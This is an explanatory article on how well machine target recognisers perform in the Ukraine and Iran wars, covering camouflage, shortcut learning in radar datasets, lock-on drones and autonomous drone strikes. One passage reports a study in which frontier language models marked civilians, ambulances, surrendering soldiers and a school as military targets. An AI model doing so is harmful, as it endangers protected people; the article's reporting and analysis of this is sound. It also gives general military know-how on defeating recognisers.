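From late May 2026, photographs showed Russian supply trucks painted with zebra stripes and swirling patterns. Russian bloggers said the paint was meant to confuse Ukrainian drones, including the Hornet, which uses AI-assisted targeting in the last phase of its flight. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin told Chapple, in *Zebra Trucks*, that the paint pushes vehicles "out of distribution", meaning they no longer look like the images the classifier was trained on.

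No one has published a count of how many painted trucks escaped attack. Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage*, reprinted from France 24, reports that one of the Russian bloggers doubted the patterns would affect modern algorithms. In the same article, Branka Marijan, a researcher at Project Ploughshares, points out that paint offers little protection against a thermal camera, which records heat from the engine instead of the painted pattern.

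The stripes also make a truck easier for people to see. The War Zone's *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* notes that operators still oversee critical decisions on many AI-assisted drones, and suggests that the paint is meant to prevent detection earlier, while the drone is searching on its own. People and recognisers have different weaknesses, so a disguise that works against one can make the vehicle easier for the other to detect.

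Using more than one sensor applies the same principle, but the benefit depends on how the system combines their outputs. Suppose two sensors make independent errors, and each flags 90% of ordinary targets, 60% of camouflaged targets and 60% of decoys.

| Rule for flagging an object | Ordinary targets | Camouflaged targets | Decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Both sensors must agree | 81% | 36% | 36% |
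| Either sensor is enough | 99% | 84% | 84% |

Requiring two sensors to agree protects against decoys but makes hiding easier, because a vehicle has to evade only one of them. Accepting a detection from either sensor makes hiding harder but gives decoys more chances to work. A second sensor helps most when it is much harder to deceive than the first, as a thermal camera should be when a truck is disguised only with paint. Dougherty's panel found no single sensor that could reliably detect every class of target through camouflage and deception.

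Convincing decoys cost even more to make when an observer can also use motion and context to identify them. A dummy that looks real in one photograph may be exposed because it never moves, is never refuelled and has no people coming and going. General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, said in 2024 that an inflatable F-35 would not be enough against advanced algorithms, and that a decoy would have to mimic a real aircraft's signature and "pattern of life". But an observer needs time to gather that kind of evidence, and a small drone in the last seconds of an attack may have only a few frames from one camera.

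### Who adapts faster?

Engineers can retrain a recogniser on photographs of captured decoys and painted trucks. Humphreys estimates this would take thousands of images of vehicles in the new paint, after which the enemy could change the pattern and start the cycle again. The UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) says that Russian forces keep testing new camouflage and that Ukrainian forces confirm they keep adapting too.

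If the enemy changes its appearance every V days and a retrained recogniser takes R days to reach the weapons, the recogniser is up to date (V − R)/V of the time, or never if R is longer than V. If the pattern changes every month, an update that takes a week keeps the recogniser current about 77% of the time, while one that takes six months is always out of date. Moore's example involved a six-month delay. Gregory Allen, who moderated that discussion, cited a colleague's view that models for Ukraine need to change every week because Russian tactics do.

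The formula is too pessimistic in some ways. An army can't repaint all its trucks overnight, and a recogniser trained on several patterns may handle the next one better. A distinctive disguise can also backfire. The War Zone points out that engineers could train drones to look for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them.

Marijan sees a risk in that reply, because a recogniser trained too aggressively on one pattern might flag a logo on a civilian vehicle or something printed on a building. Engineers rushing to restore the detection rate may not have time to measure this, since they would need new civilian images as well as pictures of the enemy's new paint. Moore's answer to the delay was to let military users label new images and retrain models themselves. In 2024 Central Command chose five vendors' tools, from about 100 submissions, for user groups to try without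 help from the vendors' engineers. The users were to grade the tools mainly on ease of use, so the exercise could show whether soldiers can update a recogniser quickly, but not whether its error rates still hold after the update.

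## Did deep learning solve the problem?

Deep learning solved the standard benchmark, but not distribution shift. Neural networks now correctly identify about 99% of the vehicles in the main MSTAR test and cope well with some changes, such as a different radar frequency. But their accuracy still falls sharply when the surroundings or the viewing angle change a lot. In one experiment on the largest public set of radar vehicle images, a network was right 97% of the time in familiar places and 23% in new ones.

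### How networks reached 99%

Recognisers in the 1990s compared images with templates or physical models, using rules written by engineers. A convolutional neural network learns its rules from labelled images. Its first layer slides small filters across the image, and each filter responds to a simple pattern, such as a bright spot beside a dark edge. Later layers combine these responses into larger patterns, and the last layer produces a score for each type of vehicle. During training, the software compares the scores with the correct labels and adjusts every filter slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many thousands of times.

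With deep learning, engineers don't have to work out which details distinguish a T-72 from a T-62, but they don't know which details the network uses.

In the standard test, a network trains on 3,671 MSTAR images of ten vehicle types and is scored on another 3,203. A network with 99% accuracy misclassifies about 32 of them. Even a small network with 300,000 parameters can score about 96%. Larger networks often need pretraining on ordinary photographs, which raised the score of one modern design, ConvNeXt-Tiny, from 55% to 98%.

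Those 32 mistakes are a poor guide to performance elsewhere, because the viewing angle barely changes between training and testing and most of the public images come from the same location, as Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *ATRNet-STAR*. Banas, Hill and colleagues, in *Novel view synthesis with compressed sensing as data augmentation for SAR ATR*, found the training and test sets so similar that the usual test gives an "overly optimistic" result, and trained on simulated images instead.

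### The tank legend

In a popular story, the US Army trains a neural network to find tanks hidden among trees. The network sorts the test photographs perfectly but does no better than chance on a new set. Somebody then notices that all the pictures with tanks were taken on cloudy days and all those without tanks on sunny days, so the network has learned to recognise the weather.

This probably never happened. Gwern Branwen's *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions of the story published since the early 1990s and finds no original source for any of them. The versions differ on whether the tanks were American, Soviet or made of plywood, and whether they stood in a forest or a desert. The giveaway is clouds, shadows, the time of day or a mistake in developing the film, depending on the version.

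The story probably began with a question at a conference in the early 1960s. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled suggesting, during a talk about a network that detected tanks, that it had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Branwen thinks the talk described work by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, who were trying to recognise tanks in aerial photographs. Their project had studied ways to remove differences in overall brightness, so Fredkin's objection may not have applied. The Army then classified the final reports, and as people retold the story, they seem to have started repeating his suggestion as fact.

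Branwen accepts that datasets can mislead networks in this way, but thinks the legend exaggerates the problem and recommends using real examples. MSTAR provides a well-documented one.

### The grass around the vehicles

In 2004 and 2005, Schumacher and colleagues showed that several recognition methods reached high scores on MSTAR by using the ground around the vehicles, which was the same in the training and test images. They warned against extrapolating MSTAR results to real conditions. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, a review by the engineer Mousa Shaya, lists several later studies that found neural networks using the ground in the same way. In 2018, Zhou, Wang and others trained a network on the ground alone, and it identified more than 40% of the vehicles correctly, against 10% by chance.

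Belloni and colleagues (2021) found that blanking out the ground in images lowered a network's accuracy from 98% to 33%, almost as much as blanking out the vehicle, which lowered it to 27%. This may overstate the network's reliance on the ground, because a vehicle surrounded by blank space is also an unfamiliar image. Geng and colleagues (2023) reduced that problem by substituting different ground, and accuracy fell to between 50% and 60%.

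The vehicles do contain enough information to identify them. Dong, Han and colleagues (2023) found in *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* that a network trained only on the vehicles did better than one trained on whole images.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, measured how much each part of the image contributes. They used Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a team's winnings among its members. Let v be the network's score for the correct vehicle type when it sees only some of three regions: the ground G, the vehicle V and the vehicle's radar shadow S. The ground's contribution is the amount it adds to v, averaged over every order in which the regions could appear:

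⅓[v(G) − v(none)] + ⅙[v(G,V) − v(V)] + ⅙[v(G,S) − v(S)] + ⅓[v(G,V,S) − v(V,S)].

Across eight networks, the ground accounted for 27% to 50% of the total contribution. In four of them, it contributed more than the vehicle. ConvNeXt-Tiny had the highest accuracy on the MSTAR test set, at 98.2%, and also relied most on the ground.

Grass can reveal the type of vehicle standing on it, because the height, density and wetness of grass affect how brightly it appears on radar. Li and colleagues compared the brightness of the vehicle with that of the ground for each vehicle type, and found that the ratio differed between types but stayed much the same between the training and test data. The details of the 1990s collection that might explain these differences aren't public.

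### Removing the vehicle from newer data

Liu and colleagues at China's National University of Defense Technology spent nearly two years on ATRNet-STAR, a dataset meant to be a harder replacement for MSTAR. They used a radar on a drone to image 40 types of civilian vehicle in five settings: a city, a factory, woodland, sandstone and bare soil. The dataset has 194,324 images, although Shaya points out that this counts each image twice, once in each of two coordinate systems.

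Shaya used both collections to measure how much of a network's score comes from the vehicle. The main network was ConvNeXt-Small, pretrained on photographs, and each figure is the average of three training runs. Shaya trained some networks on whole images, some on images with a square around the vehicle blanked out, and some on only that square. Each network was tested on the same kind of image it was trained on, so that blank areas would not be new to it.

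| Test | Whole image | Vehicle removed | Vehicle only | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, familiar scenes | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 2.5% |

On MSTAR, a 16-pixel-wide border of grass was enough to identify nearly three in four vehicles. In ATRNet-STAR's familiar scenes, the surroundings alone gave 63.3% accuracy, 25 times that of guessing. Shaya also tested whether the position of the blank square covering the vehicle revealed its type. A network that saw only the position scored 5.2%, so position explains very little of the 63.3%.

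ATRNet-STAR's variety therefore didn't remove the shortcut, probably because Liu and colleagues could not move the vehicles often. If a bus stays beside the same wall in many images, a model can learn to identify the bus by the wall. The images for the familiar-scenes test were also split at random, so nearly identical views of one parked vehicle can end up in both the training and test sets.

The last row of the table shows the shortcut failing when networks trained on scenes of sandstone and bare soil were tested on city, factory and woodland scenes. Accuracy on whole images fell from 96.8%, measured on images from the training scenes that were not used in training, to 22.8% in the new scenes. Hiding the surroundings raised it by eight points, so the background was making the networks less accurate in new places.

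But the background explains only part of the drop. Networks given only the square around the vehicle still fell from 94.7% to 30.8%. Walls and trees can block the radar's view of a vehicle or add their own echoes to the vehicle's, and neither happens on open ground. The square was 80 pixels wide and a typical vehicle's outline box was only 45, so the square also contained a good deal of ground. Some of the remaining loss could therefore come from the surroundings.

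The new-scenes test is also harsh. Only 11 of the 40 vehicle types appear on bare soil, so the network had seen the other 29 in just one kind of place. It also had to tell similar civilian vehicles apart, including different makes of mini car. An army would care much less about mixing those up than about confusing a tank with a lorry, so 22.8% shouldn't be taken as a forecast for military targets.

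Shaya is a single author who tested few networks, and nobody else has yet published the same masking experiments on ATRNet-STAR. But the collapse in new scenes has independent support. Liu and colleagues ran ten networks on the same split, and the best scored 33.6%.

### Angles, and gaps in the library

Shaya then varied the depression angle while keeping the number of training images fixed at 230 for each vehicle type. Networks trained at a single angle were right 83% to 89% of the time when tested at that angle. Accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees.

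Accuracy varied widely around these averages. A network trained at 30 degrees scored 71% at 45 degrees, but one trained at 45 degrees scored only 42% at 60 degrees, even though both gaps were 15 degrees. Shadows and overlapping echoes probably change fastest at steep angles. Adding a second training angle could lower accuracy, because the total number of images was fixed and fewer were left for the first angle. Accuracy at 45 degrees fell from 71% to 64% when images at 15 degrees replaced half of the 30-degree images. Extra angles might help if the total were larger.

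A real target library is more likely to lack an angle for a few vehicles than for all of them, perhaps because nobody could photograph a rare vehicle from a steep angle. To imitate this, Shaya trained the network on images of 30 vehicle types at two angles and ten other types at only one, then tested it on those ten types at the angle they were missing.

| Angle gap | Accuracy if all 40 types are missing at the test angle | Accuracy on the ten missing types if the other 30 are present |
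|---|---|---|
| 15° | 71.0% | 68.6% |
| 30° | 41.0% | 28.7% |
| 45° | 22.4% | 9.0% |

Completing the library for the other vehicles made the network worse at recognising those with missing angles. At the largest gap, it labelled 89.5% of their images as one of the 30 types it had seen at that angle. The network seems to have learned a shortcut, that any image taken from this angle must show one of those 30.

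In a war, an army might have images of enemy vehicles from every angle but only a few images of an ally's vehicles. At an angle those few images don't cover, the recogniser would tend to label an allied vehicle as an enemy type. It would still do well on the enemy vehicles, so its users would have little reason to doubt it. Shaya suggests sending an image to an analyst whenever its angle is far from the nearest library entry for a candidate type. This doesn't require a better network, because the radar's angle is always known.

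The experiment covered only three pairs of angles, and the results varied depending on which vehicles were missing. At the largest gap, accuracy ranged from about 3% to 13%.

### A network raised on radar

ConvNeXt was trained on photographs before radar images, which might explain why it relied on the wrong cues. SARATR-X is a foundation model, a large network that learns general patterns before a specific task. Its early training used about 180,000 radar images, with parts of each hidden for the network to fill in. It then needed far fewer labelled examples to learn a new set of vehicles.

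Shaya expected this to help if radar training taught the network what vehicles look like. Instead, SARATR-X relied more on the background than ConvNeXt did. With the vehicle removed, it scored 79.2% on MSTAR and 67.5% on ATRNet-STAR, four to six points higher than ConvNeXt. On whole images the two networks scored almost the same, so the usual test would not have revealed the difference.

One possible explanation is that filling in hidden patches mostly teaches a network about terrain, because terrain covers most of a radar image. Shaya did not test this. The comparison also covered only one foundation model and one way of adapting it, so other choices might narrow the gap.

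In new scenes, SARATR-X scored 16.8% and ConvNeXt scored 22.8%. Liu and colleagues found the opposite order, with 19.5% for SARATR-X and 16.5% for ConvNeXt. The ranking evidently depends on details of the training, but both networks failed in both tests.

### Do the remedies work?

Researchers have tried to fix these failures by changing the training data and by building knowledge of radar into the network's design. Liu and colleagues tested ten networks under the same shifts, and the results for four of them show uneven progress.

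| What changed after training | ConvNeXt | SARATR-X | HDANet | LDSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random split) | 96.0% | 96.4% | 89.1% | 88.2% |
| Radar band | 88.4% | 89.2% | 79.5% | 60.9% |
| Polarisation of the radar waves | 83.1% | 84.6% | 63.1% | 55.1% |
| Depression angle, from 15° to 30–60° | 43.1% | 39.9% | 32.9% | 28.3% |
| Side from which the radar sees the vehicle | 21.1% | 26.4% | 16.4% | 22.5% |
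| Scene | 16.5% | 19.5% | 33.6% | 29.7% |

The second and third rows show a success for deep learning. The networks in the second row were trained at 9.6 gigahertz and tested at 14.6, and the best of them lost only about seven points. An army that changed its radar's frequency this much might not need a whole new library. Results in the last three rows are much worse, and Liu and colleagues write that they found no good method for handling changes of scene and angle.

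HDANet learns to outline the vehicle as well as identify it, which should make it rely less on the background. It was the most accurate model in new scenes, with the largest gain in woodland, where it scored 27.6% and ConvNeXt scored 4.2%. But it was still wrong two-thirds of the time across all the new scenes, and it did worse than ConvNeXt in all the other test conditions.

Li and colleagues randomised the brightness of the ground so that it no longer matched the vehicle type. The networks then relied less on the ground, but the larger ones still used its texture. Dong and colleagues added a training term that penalises reliance on the background, and it improved existing networks on MSTAR. This is weak evidence about how the networks would perform in new places, since every MSTAR image has grass in it.

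**Using the physics of radar.** Most networks use only the strength of each echo. LDSF also uses its phase, the point in the wave's cycle at which the echo arrives, and represents a vehicle as a set of strong reflectors and the relations between them. This helped it distinguish vehicles from trees. But phase is very sensitive to the radar's angle and frequency, and LDSF's performance fell more than ConvNeXt's when the depression angle or the radar band changed. Zhou and colleagues, who surveyed how modern networks use older physical ideas, still call it challenging to deploy radar recognisers in real operations.

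Like the designers of the MSTAR programme, some researchers use computer models to predict how a vehicle will look on radar, but these researchers train on the predictions. Simulated grass and noise don't look quite like the real thing, so training on the simulated images creates its own distribution shift.

Kim, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Segmented Randomization*, measured that shift and then reduced it. They trained eight networks only on simulated images of ten vehicle types and tested them on real images, where accuracy ranged from 36% to 79%. They then altered the simulated images at random during training. Software separated the darker pixels, mostly ground and shadow, from the bright ones, mostly vehicle. It then changed the brightness and contrast of the darker pixels and added noise to the whole image. Training on many versions of the ground kept the networks from depending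 on any one of them, and accuracy rose to between 88% and 95%.

This is the most encouraging result of any of the remedies. The networks were trained without any real radar images of the vehicles, and they also scored 88% to 94% when Kim and colleagues pasted the real vehicles on to other real ground. But the depression angles in training and testing differed by three degrees at most, the images covered only 70 degrees of the circle around each vehicle, and there was only one individual vehicle of each type. The method deals with unfamiliar ground, but the experiment barely tested the other shifts.

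Accuracy is much lower when the simulated views are sparse. Banas and colleagues gave a network 50 simulated images per vehicle, clustered around ten directions, and it correctly identified 47.7% of the real vehicles. An algorithm that calculated the views in between raised this to 57.3%. The algorithm had trouble with reflectors hidden in all the original views, because the data contained no sign of them.

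Liu and colleagues found that accuracy rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of training images, when the test images are taken under conditions similar to those of the training images. Each doubling of the data therefore adds about the same number of percentage points, but requires twice as many new images as the previous doubling.

More training images from one angle seem to help with a small change of view but do almost nothing for a large one. Liu and colleagues trained a ConvNeXt on about 24,000 images at 15 degrees, nearly three times as many as Shaya used. Their model scored 63% at 30 degrees, compared with 55% for Shaya's, but at 60 degrees the scores were 21% and 22%. The comparison is rough because the two training procedures also differed in other ways.

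More varied data should help more, provided it includes the conditions of use. Even ATRNet-STAR leaves out many conditions. The drone flew mostly at night, in light wind and without rain, and the team kept the vehicles apart, so a network trained on the dataset would have no examples of a crowded car park in a storm.

### General-purpose models

There is little evidence so far on whether vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, are reliable recognisers. They might avoid the shortage of data because they are trained on a large part of the internet, which covers far more places and vehicles than any military collection.

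*Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* describes training a language-vision model to identify objects in radar images. After brief extra training on eleven types of object, the best version scored 98%, but the researchers picked it by its test score. The versions they saved averaged about 96%. At the end of training, the model began to output names of vehicles that don't exist, such as a "D-72".

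Most of the model's mistakes involved two armoured vehicles, the BMP-2 and the BTR-70. The researchers noticed that they had used a particular piece of software to convert the images of only these two types, and that most of the other types came from a different test site. They suspect the model had learned to recognise traces of the file compression. If so, even a model with billions of parameters and broad training had relied on a shortcut, and this one was less relevant to vehicles than grass.

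According to press reports, Anthropic's Claude, a general-purpose model, has played a part in targeting in the war in Iran. Dorsey (2026) argues in *Testing the Limits* that the debate about fully autonomous weapons distracts from tools like this, which help people select, identify and prioritise targets.

In November 2026, the testing company Vals AI published *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons*, a study of 14 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepSeek and others. The company built a virtual battlefield set in eastern Ukraine, with trenches, villages, soldiers, civilians, journalists, ambulances and medics. It saved pictures from almost 200 camera positions that imitated the views from attack and observation drones, and asked the models to mark the military targets. The models often marked civilians, ambulances, and soldiers who were surrendering or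 too badly hurt to fight.

These results can't be turned into an error rate. Vals AI studied whether models would take part in such a task, and says it did not specifically evaluate targeting accuracy or compliance with the law of armed conflict. According to Militarnyi's *AI Against the Rules of War* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 marked at least one target in 71% of its responses and GPT-6 Astra in 6%. Many of those marks may have been on real military targets, and a low figure may mean that a model declined the task, not that it was better at telling soldiers from civilians. Most of the drone pictures were also computer-generated, and the radar experiments show how much can change between simulated and real images.

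The study also does not show why a model marked an ambulance as a target. The model may have mistaken the ambulance for a military vehicle, which would be a failure of recognition, or it may have recognised the ambulance and marked it anyway, which better recognition would not fix. Testers could distinguish the two by asking the model to name each object before asking which ones are targets.

Another test used real satellite images of Minab, Iran, where a school stands next to a military complex. Many of the models marked the school as a target. A US strike had hit the school in February 2026 and killed more than 150 civilians, most of them children. From above, a school can look much like any other building beside a base, so even a model with excellent vision might need a reliable map of civilian sites to avoid marking it as a target.

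## How well do learned recognisers work in current wars?

Learned recognisers are good at steering drones into targets that a pilot has already chosen, with one reported hit rate of around 80%. They do less well at finding and identifying targets, with published figures ranging from under 50% to about 70%, none of which comes with a false alarm rate. Russia and Ukraine are also testing drones that choose their own targets, but neither has published how often those drones choose correctly.

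### Flagging objects for analysts

The US military's Maven Smart System combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals, and labels possible targets. Air Force Times reports that it could correctly identify objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy was below 30%. These are Pentagon figures that Bloomberg published in 2024. Unfavourable figures from the customer are more believable than favourable ones would be from Palantir, which sells the system under a $1.3 billion contract.

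"Correctly identify" could describe two different tests. If someone had already marked the objects, 60% is the share that the software named correctly. If the software also had to find them, the figure combines detection and naming. Either way, the figure doesn't give the precision, so a commander can't tell from it how many of Maven's flags are likely to be correct.

The overall figure also depends on the weather in the test images. Suppose the software is right 70% of the time in clear conditions and 30% in bad ones. It would score 60% on a test set with a quarter of its images taken in bad conditions, but 40% in a winter campaign where three-quarters of the images were taken in such conditions.

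Newer reports describe how much the US military uses Maven, but not how accurately it recognises objects. By 2026 the system included Anthropic's Claude, which ranked targets by importance, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. Vision software has improved a great deal since 2024, so a current recogniser would probably score above 60% on the same images. The drop in accuracy in bad conditions may have shrunk too, but the drop fits the pattern of earlier tests, and nobody has published figures showing that it has disappeared.

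Ukraine's nearest equivalent is Avengers, which looks for Russian equipment in drone video. While showcasing the system at a defence conference in London in 2025, the Defence Ministry said that Avengers could identify about 70% of enemy equipment and took 2.2 seconds per object. UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine's Battlefield AI Do?* repeats these figures.

The 70% figure depends on a count of the equipment in the video. If people made that count by eye, it would leave out any vehicle hidden well enough to escape both them and the software, and the real detection rate against camouflaged vehicles would be lower.

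False alarms matter at least as much, because Ukrainian drones along the front produce more than 50,000 video streams a month, or about 1,700 a day. If Avengers raised one false alarm per stream and an analyst needed a minute to dismiss each, dismissing them all would take 28 hours of work a day, or 280 hours at ten per stream.

### How lock-on guidance works

The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone watches video from its camera and steers it by radio. A jammer near the target can drown out the pilot's commands. In open air, radio power falls with the square of the distance, so if the jammer and the pilot's transmitter are equally powerful, the jamming that reaches the drone is stronger than the commands by a factor of

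(distance to pilot / distance to jammer)².

For a drone 10 kilometres from its pilot and 1 kilometre from the jammer, that factor is 100. At 100 metres from the jammer, it is about 10,000. Better antennas and frequency changes alter these numbers, but the link still tends to fail in the last moments of an attack, when the pilot needs it most. Hills and buildings can also block the signal as the drone descends.

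Lock-on guidance lets software fly the drone in the last moments of an attack. In a typical design, the pilot marks an object on the screen and the software stores its appearance. It then searches each new video frame near the object's last position for the best match, and steers the drone towards it. It updates the stored picture as the object grows larger in the frame. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), a Ukrainian study of Russia's autonomous long-range weapons, explains that this keeps a drone on course towards a moving target despite jamming and blocked signals.

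A reporter for NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) watched a demonstration of the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, a drone whose onboard computer takes over for the last 500 metres, which takes 18 seconds at 100 kilometres an hour. The pilot selected an old car on a dirt road, saw a red flash that confirmed the lock, and let go of the control stick. The drone then flew itself to the car.

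The Fourth Law, the company that makes the drone, ran the demonstration, and the target was an easy one, a single car on a country road. The company's founder also told NPR that AI "can make you 10,000 times more effective", but NPR's report includes no test that supports this number. Dozens of Ukrainian military units already use the drone, which is better evidence, but it doesn't show how often the drone hits.

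Distribution shift is a much smaller problem for tracking than for recognition, because tracking software compares the object with how it looked a fraction of a second earlier. A new paint scheme or an unfamiliar type of truck makes little difference. Tracking can still fail if smoke covers the vehicle, or if it passes behind trees or close to a similar vehicle. The Lupynis also carries a neural network that recognises vehicles, light armour, tanks and flying objects, and this network does depend on its training footage.

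Lock-on can make a pilot's mistake harder to correct. If the pilot realises after the handover that the vehicle is an ambulance, jamming may block the command to call off the attack, even though it no longer stops the drone.

### Hits and correct choices

According to Kirichenko (2025), writing for the US Army War College, AI raised the accuracy of FPV strikes from 30–50% to around 80%. That would reduce the average number of drones Ukraine uses for each hit from two or three to about 1.25.

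*Ukraine's AI drones are now actively deployed in combat*, a Reuters story carried by The Christian Science Monitor in October 2024, also reported that AI-guided drones were far more likely to hit their targets in early tests, though only a small part of the fleet had the technology. *Smart weapons*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, later reported more than 70 AI and computer-vision systems in use and more than 200 companies producing AI-enabled drones. The ministry wants to fit such software to every front-line drone. It also runs the marketplace where units obtain these products, so it has an interest in promoting them.

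A person usually picked the target, so these results don't measure how well a machine tells targets apart. The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones*, citing Reuters, describes a pilot, call sign Mex, who hit what appeared to be a Russian tank about 20 kilometres away. Mex said the hit would probably have been impossible without AI guidance. This is evidence that the guidance worked, but it would have worked just as well if the tank was a decoy.

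If a share s of the chosen objects are real targets, and a drone hits its chosen object with probability h, then out of 100 attacks, 100 × s × h hit real targets and 100 × (1 − s) × h hit something else. The values of s below are invented to show how s and h combine.

| Who chooses the target | Correct choices (s) | Hit rate (h) | Real targets hit | Other objects hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, without lock-on | 95% | 40% | 38 | 2 |
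| Pilot, with lock-on | 95% | 80% | 76 | 4 |
| Software, with lock-on | 60% | 80% | 48 | 32 |

Better guidance doubles both the real targets hit and the mistaken strikes. The second and third rows have the same hit rate, but one has eight times as many mistaken strikes as the other. An army that published only its hit rate would hide that difference.

### Drones that choose for themselves

The title of the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) fairly summarised the situation in June 2025. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* likewise described fully autonomous warfare as an aspiration. As of August 2026, armed forces still widely used machine vision only to lock on to targets an operator had chosen, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation.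 But by then both sides were testing drones that choose targets without an operator.

The earliest claim comes from Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, a Ukrainian developer of unmanned systems who has a professional interest in being first. Komersant's *Ukrainian AI-powered drones are already selecting their own targets*, published in June 2026, reports him saying that autonomous drones carried out a combat mission near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar about two years earlier, during the Ukrainian counteroffensive. That counteroffensive took place in 2023, so the date is uncertain.

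The best-documented case is the attack of 6 July 2026 in Zaporizhzhia, in which a small Russian drone called a Molniya killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators examined the wreckage of this drone and other Molniyas. The drones had cameras and Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers but no antennas for contact with an operator. The drone that killed the civilians was in a group of about six, which transmitted no radio signals. One of the minicomputers held unencrypted terrain images for navigation and code that, the investigators said, showed which kinds of targets the drone was trained to recognise. They believe an operator programs the drone to fly to a place such as a petrol station, where the software picks the final target, for instance a propane tank.

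The missing antenna is strong evidence that nobody was steering the drone at the end, but weaker evidence that software chose the target, because a drone flying to stored coordinates doesn't need an antenna either. The case for autonomous selection therefore depends mainly on the code. New York Times reporters photographed Nvidia modules in the wreckage of two other drones, which supports the claim about the hardware. Readers have to rely on Ukrainian officials and experts, whose country is at war with Russia, for an account of what the software did.

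The deaths are also weak evidence of the recogniser's accuracy. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) reports that the drone was heading for the petrol station but crashed into a wall, and that its debris killed the three people. The steering may have failed, and the recogniser may never have selected a target. If the drone had worked as the investigators describe, it could have correctly identified a propane tank at a civilian petrol station and killed more people. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) calls these the first documented civilian deaths from such a drone.

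Cost is no longer much of an obstacle. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN explain that a computer comparable to the credit-card-sized Raspberry Pi 4 is enough for visual navigation and lock-on, while a Jetson Orin can also detect and classify objects. Once a drone can do that, the only step left to full autonomy is removing the operator's confirmation. The Jetson costs a few hundred dollars. Ruberry (2026) points out in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that Nvidia does not sell it in Russia, but buyers can get it through resale markets.

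The same study argues that even if the algorithms were wrong 25% of the time, the large number of weapons would make up for it. That is true of missed targets. If three drones attack and each independently has a 75% chance of choosing correctly, the chance that at least one does is 98%. But using more drones also leads to more mistaken strikes, and 100 drones would make about 25 wrong choices. Drones with the same software also tend to make the same mistakes, so all three could attack the same wrong object.

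Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, says the country is running its own tests in Russian-occupied Crimea. Meduza wrote in August that nobody had reported deaths from them. In October 2026, Martyshchenko's *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* ("Found it, hit it, now without an operator"), published by Radio Svoboda, quoted a Ukrainian soldier praising software that can spot a target a kilometre away and put a box around it when the pilot may not see it. This praise from a user, rather than a seller, suggests that the software finds some targets people would miss. A pilot may therefore have to approve an attack on something that only the software has detected.

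Ukrainian soldiers likewise say that people still decide whether to attack, according to *Ucraina testează drone bazate pe IA* (2026) from Radio Europa Liberă, a sister service of Radio Svoboda. But developers warn in *Ukrajina testira dronove s umjetnom inteligencijom* (2026), from another sister service, Radio Slobodna Evropa, that autonomous weapons are getting closer.

### Jammed drones over Kyiv

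In early December 2026, Russia attacked Kyiv in daylight with jet-powered drones. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that the drones in the 2 December strike used an autonomous guidance system. Serhii Beskrestnov, a technology adviser to President Zelenskyy, said that two zones of jamming over the city stop drones that need satellite navigation or radio, but not autonomous ones (UNITED24 Media, *Why Ukraine's Electronic Warfare Defenses Can't Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*). He also said that the jamming has forced Russian drones to select targets with their onboard systems (NV, *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically*, 2026).

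The drone's program determines what it does next. In *Росія дедалі частіше б'є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times report, Beskrestnov explains that the standard program keeps the drone searching for a target until it runs out of fuel, while another makes it strike anywhere. Stanovych (2026), in *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen*, likewise reports that drones thrown off course hit whatever is nearby.

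A drone that searches until its fuel runs out is dangerous when its intended target is somewhere else. The cautious rate from the Air Force's 2005 study, used in the earlier formula for an area with no target, would give a 63% chance of a false strike after 50 square kilometres and 95% after 150. The rate for these drones is unknown and could be far higher over a city. Jamming has in effect caused a distribution shift, because a recogniser meant for the area around a planned target may search a residential district instead.

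On 2 December a drone struck a car park beside the National Opera and damaged the German embassy. The next day, one drone hit the roof of a shopping centre in the Obolon district and killed at least four people, and another hit an apartment block and killed one.

None of these impacts shows by itself that software picked the building. Moroziuk (2026), in *'Very difficult to defeat'*, describes long-range Russian drones that carry cameras and relay radio signals to one another through mesh networks. A distant operator could use this link to steer a drone precisely into a building in Kyiv. A stray hit could equally come from a navigation error or from a program that strikes anywhere. To work out how often the recognisers choose correctly, investigators would need to know what each drone was programmed to find and whether anyone was steering it.

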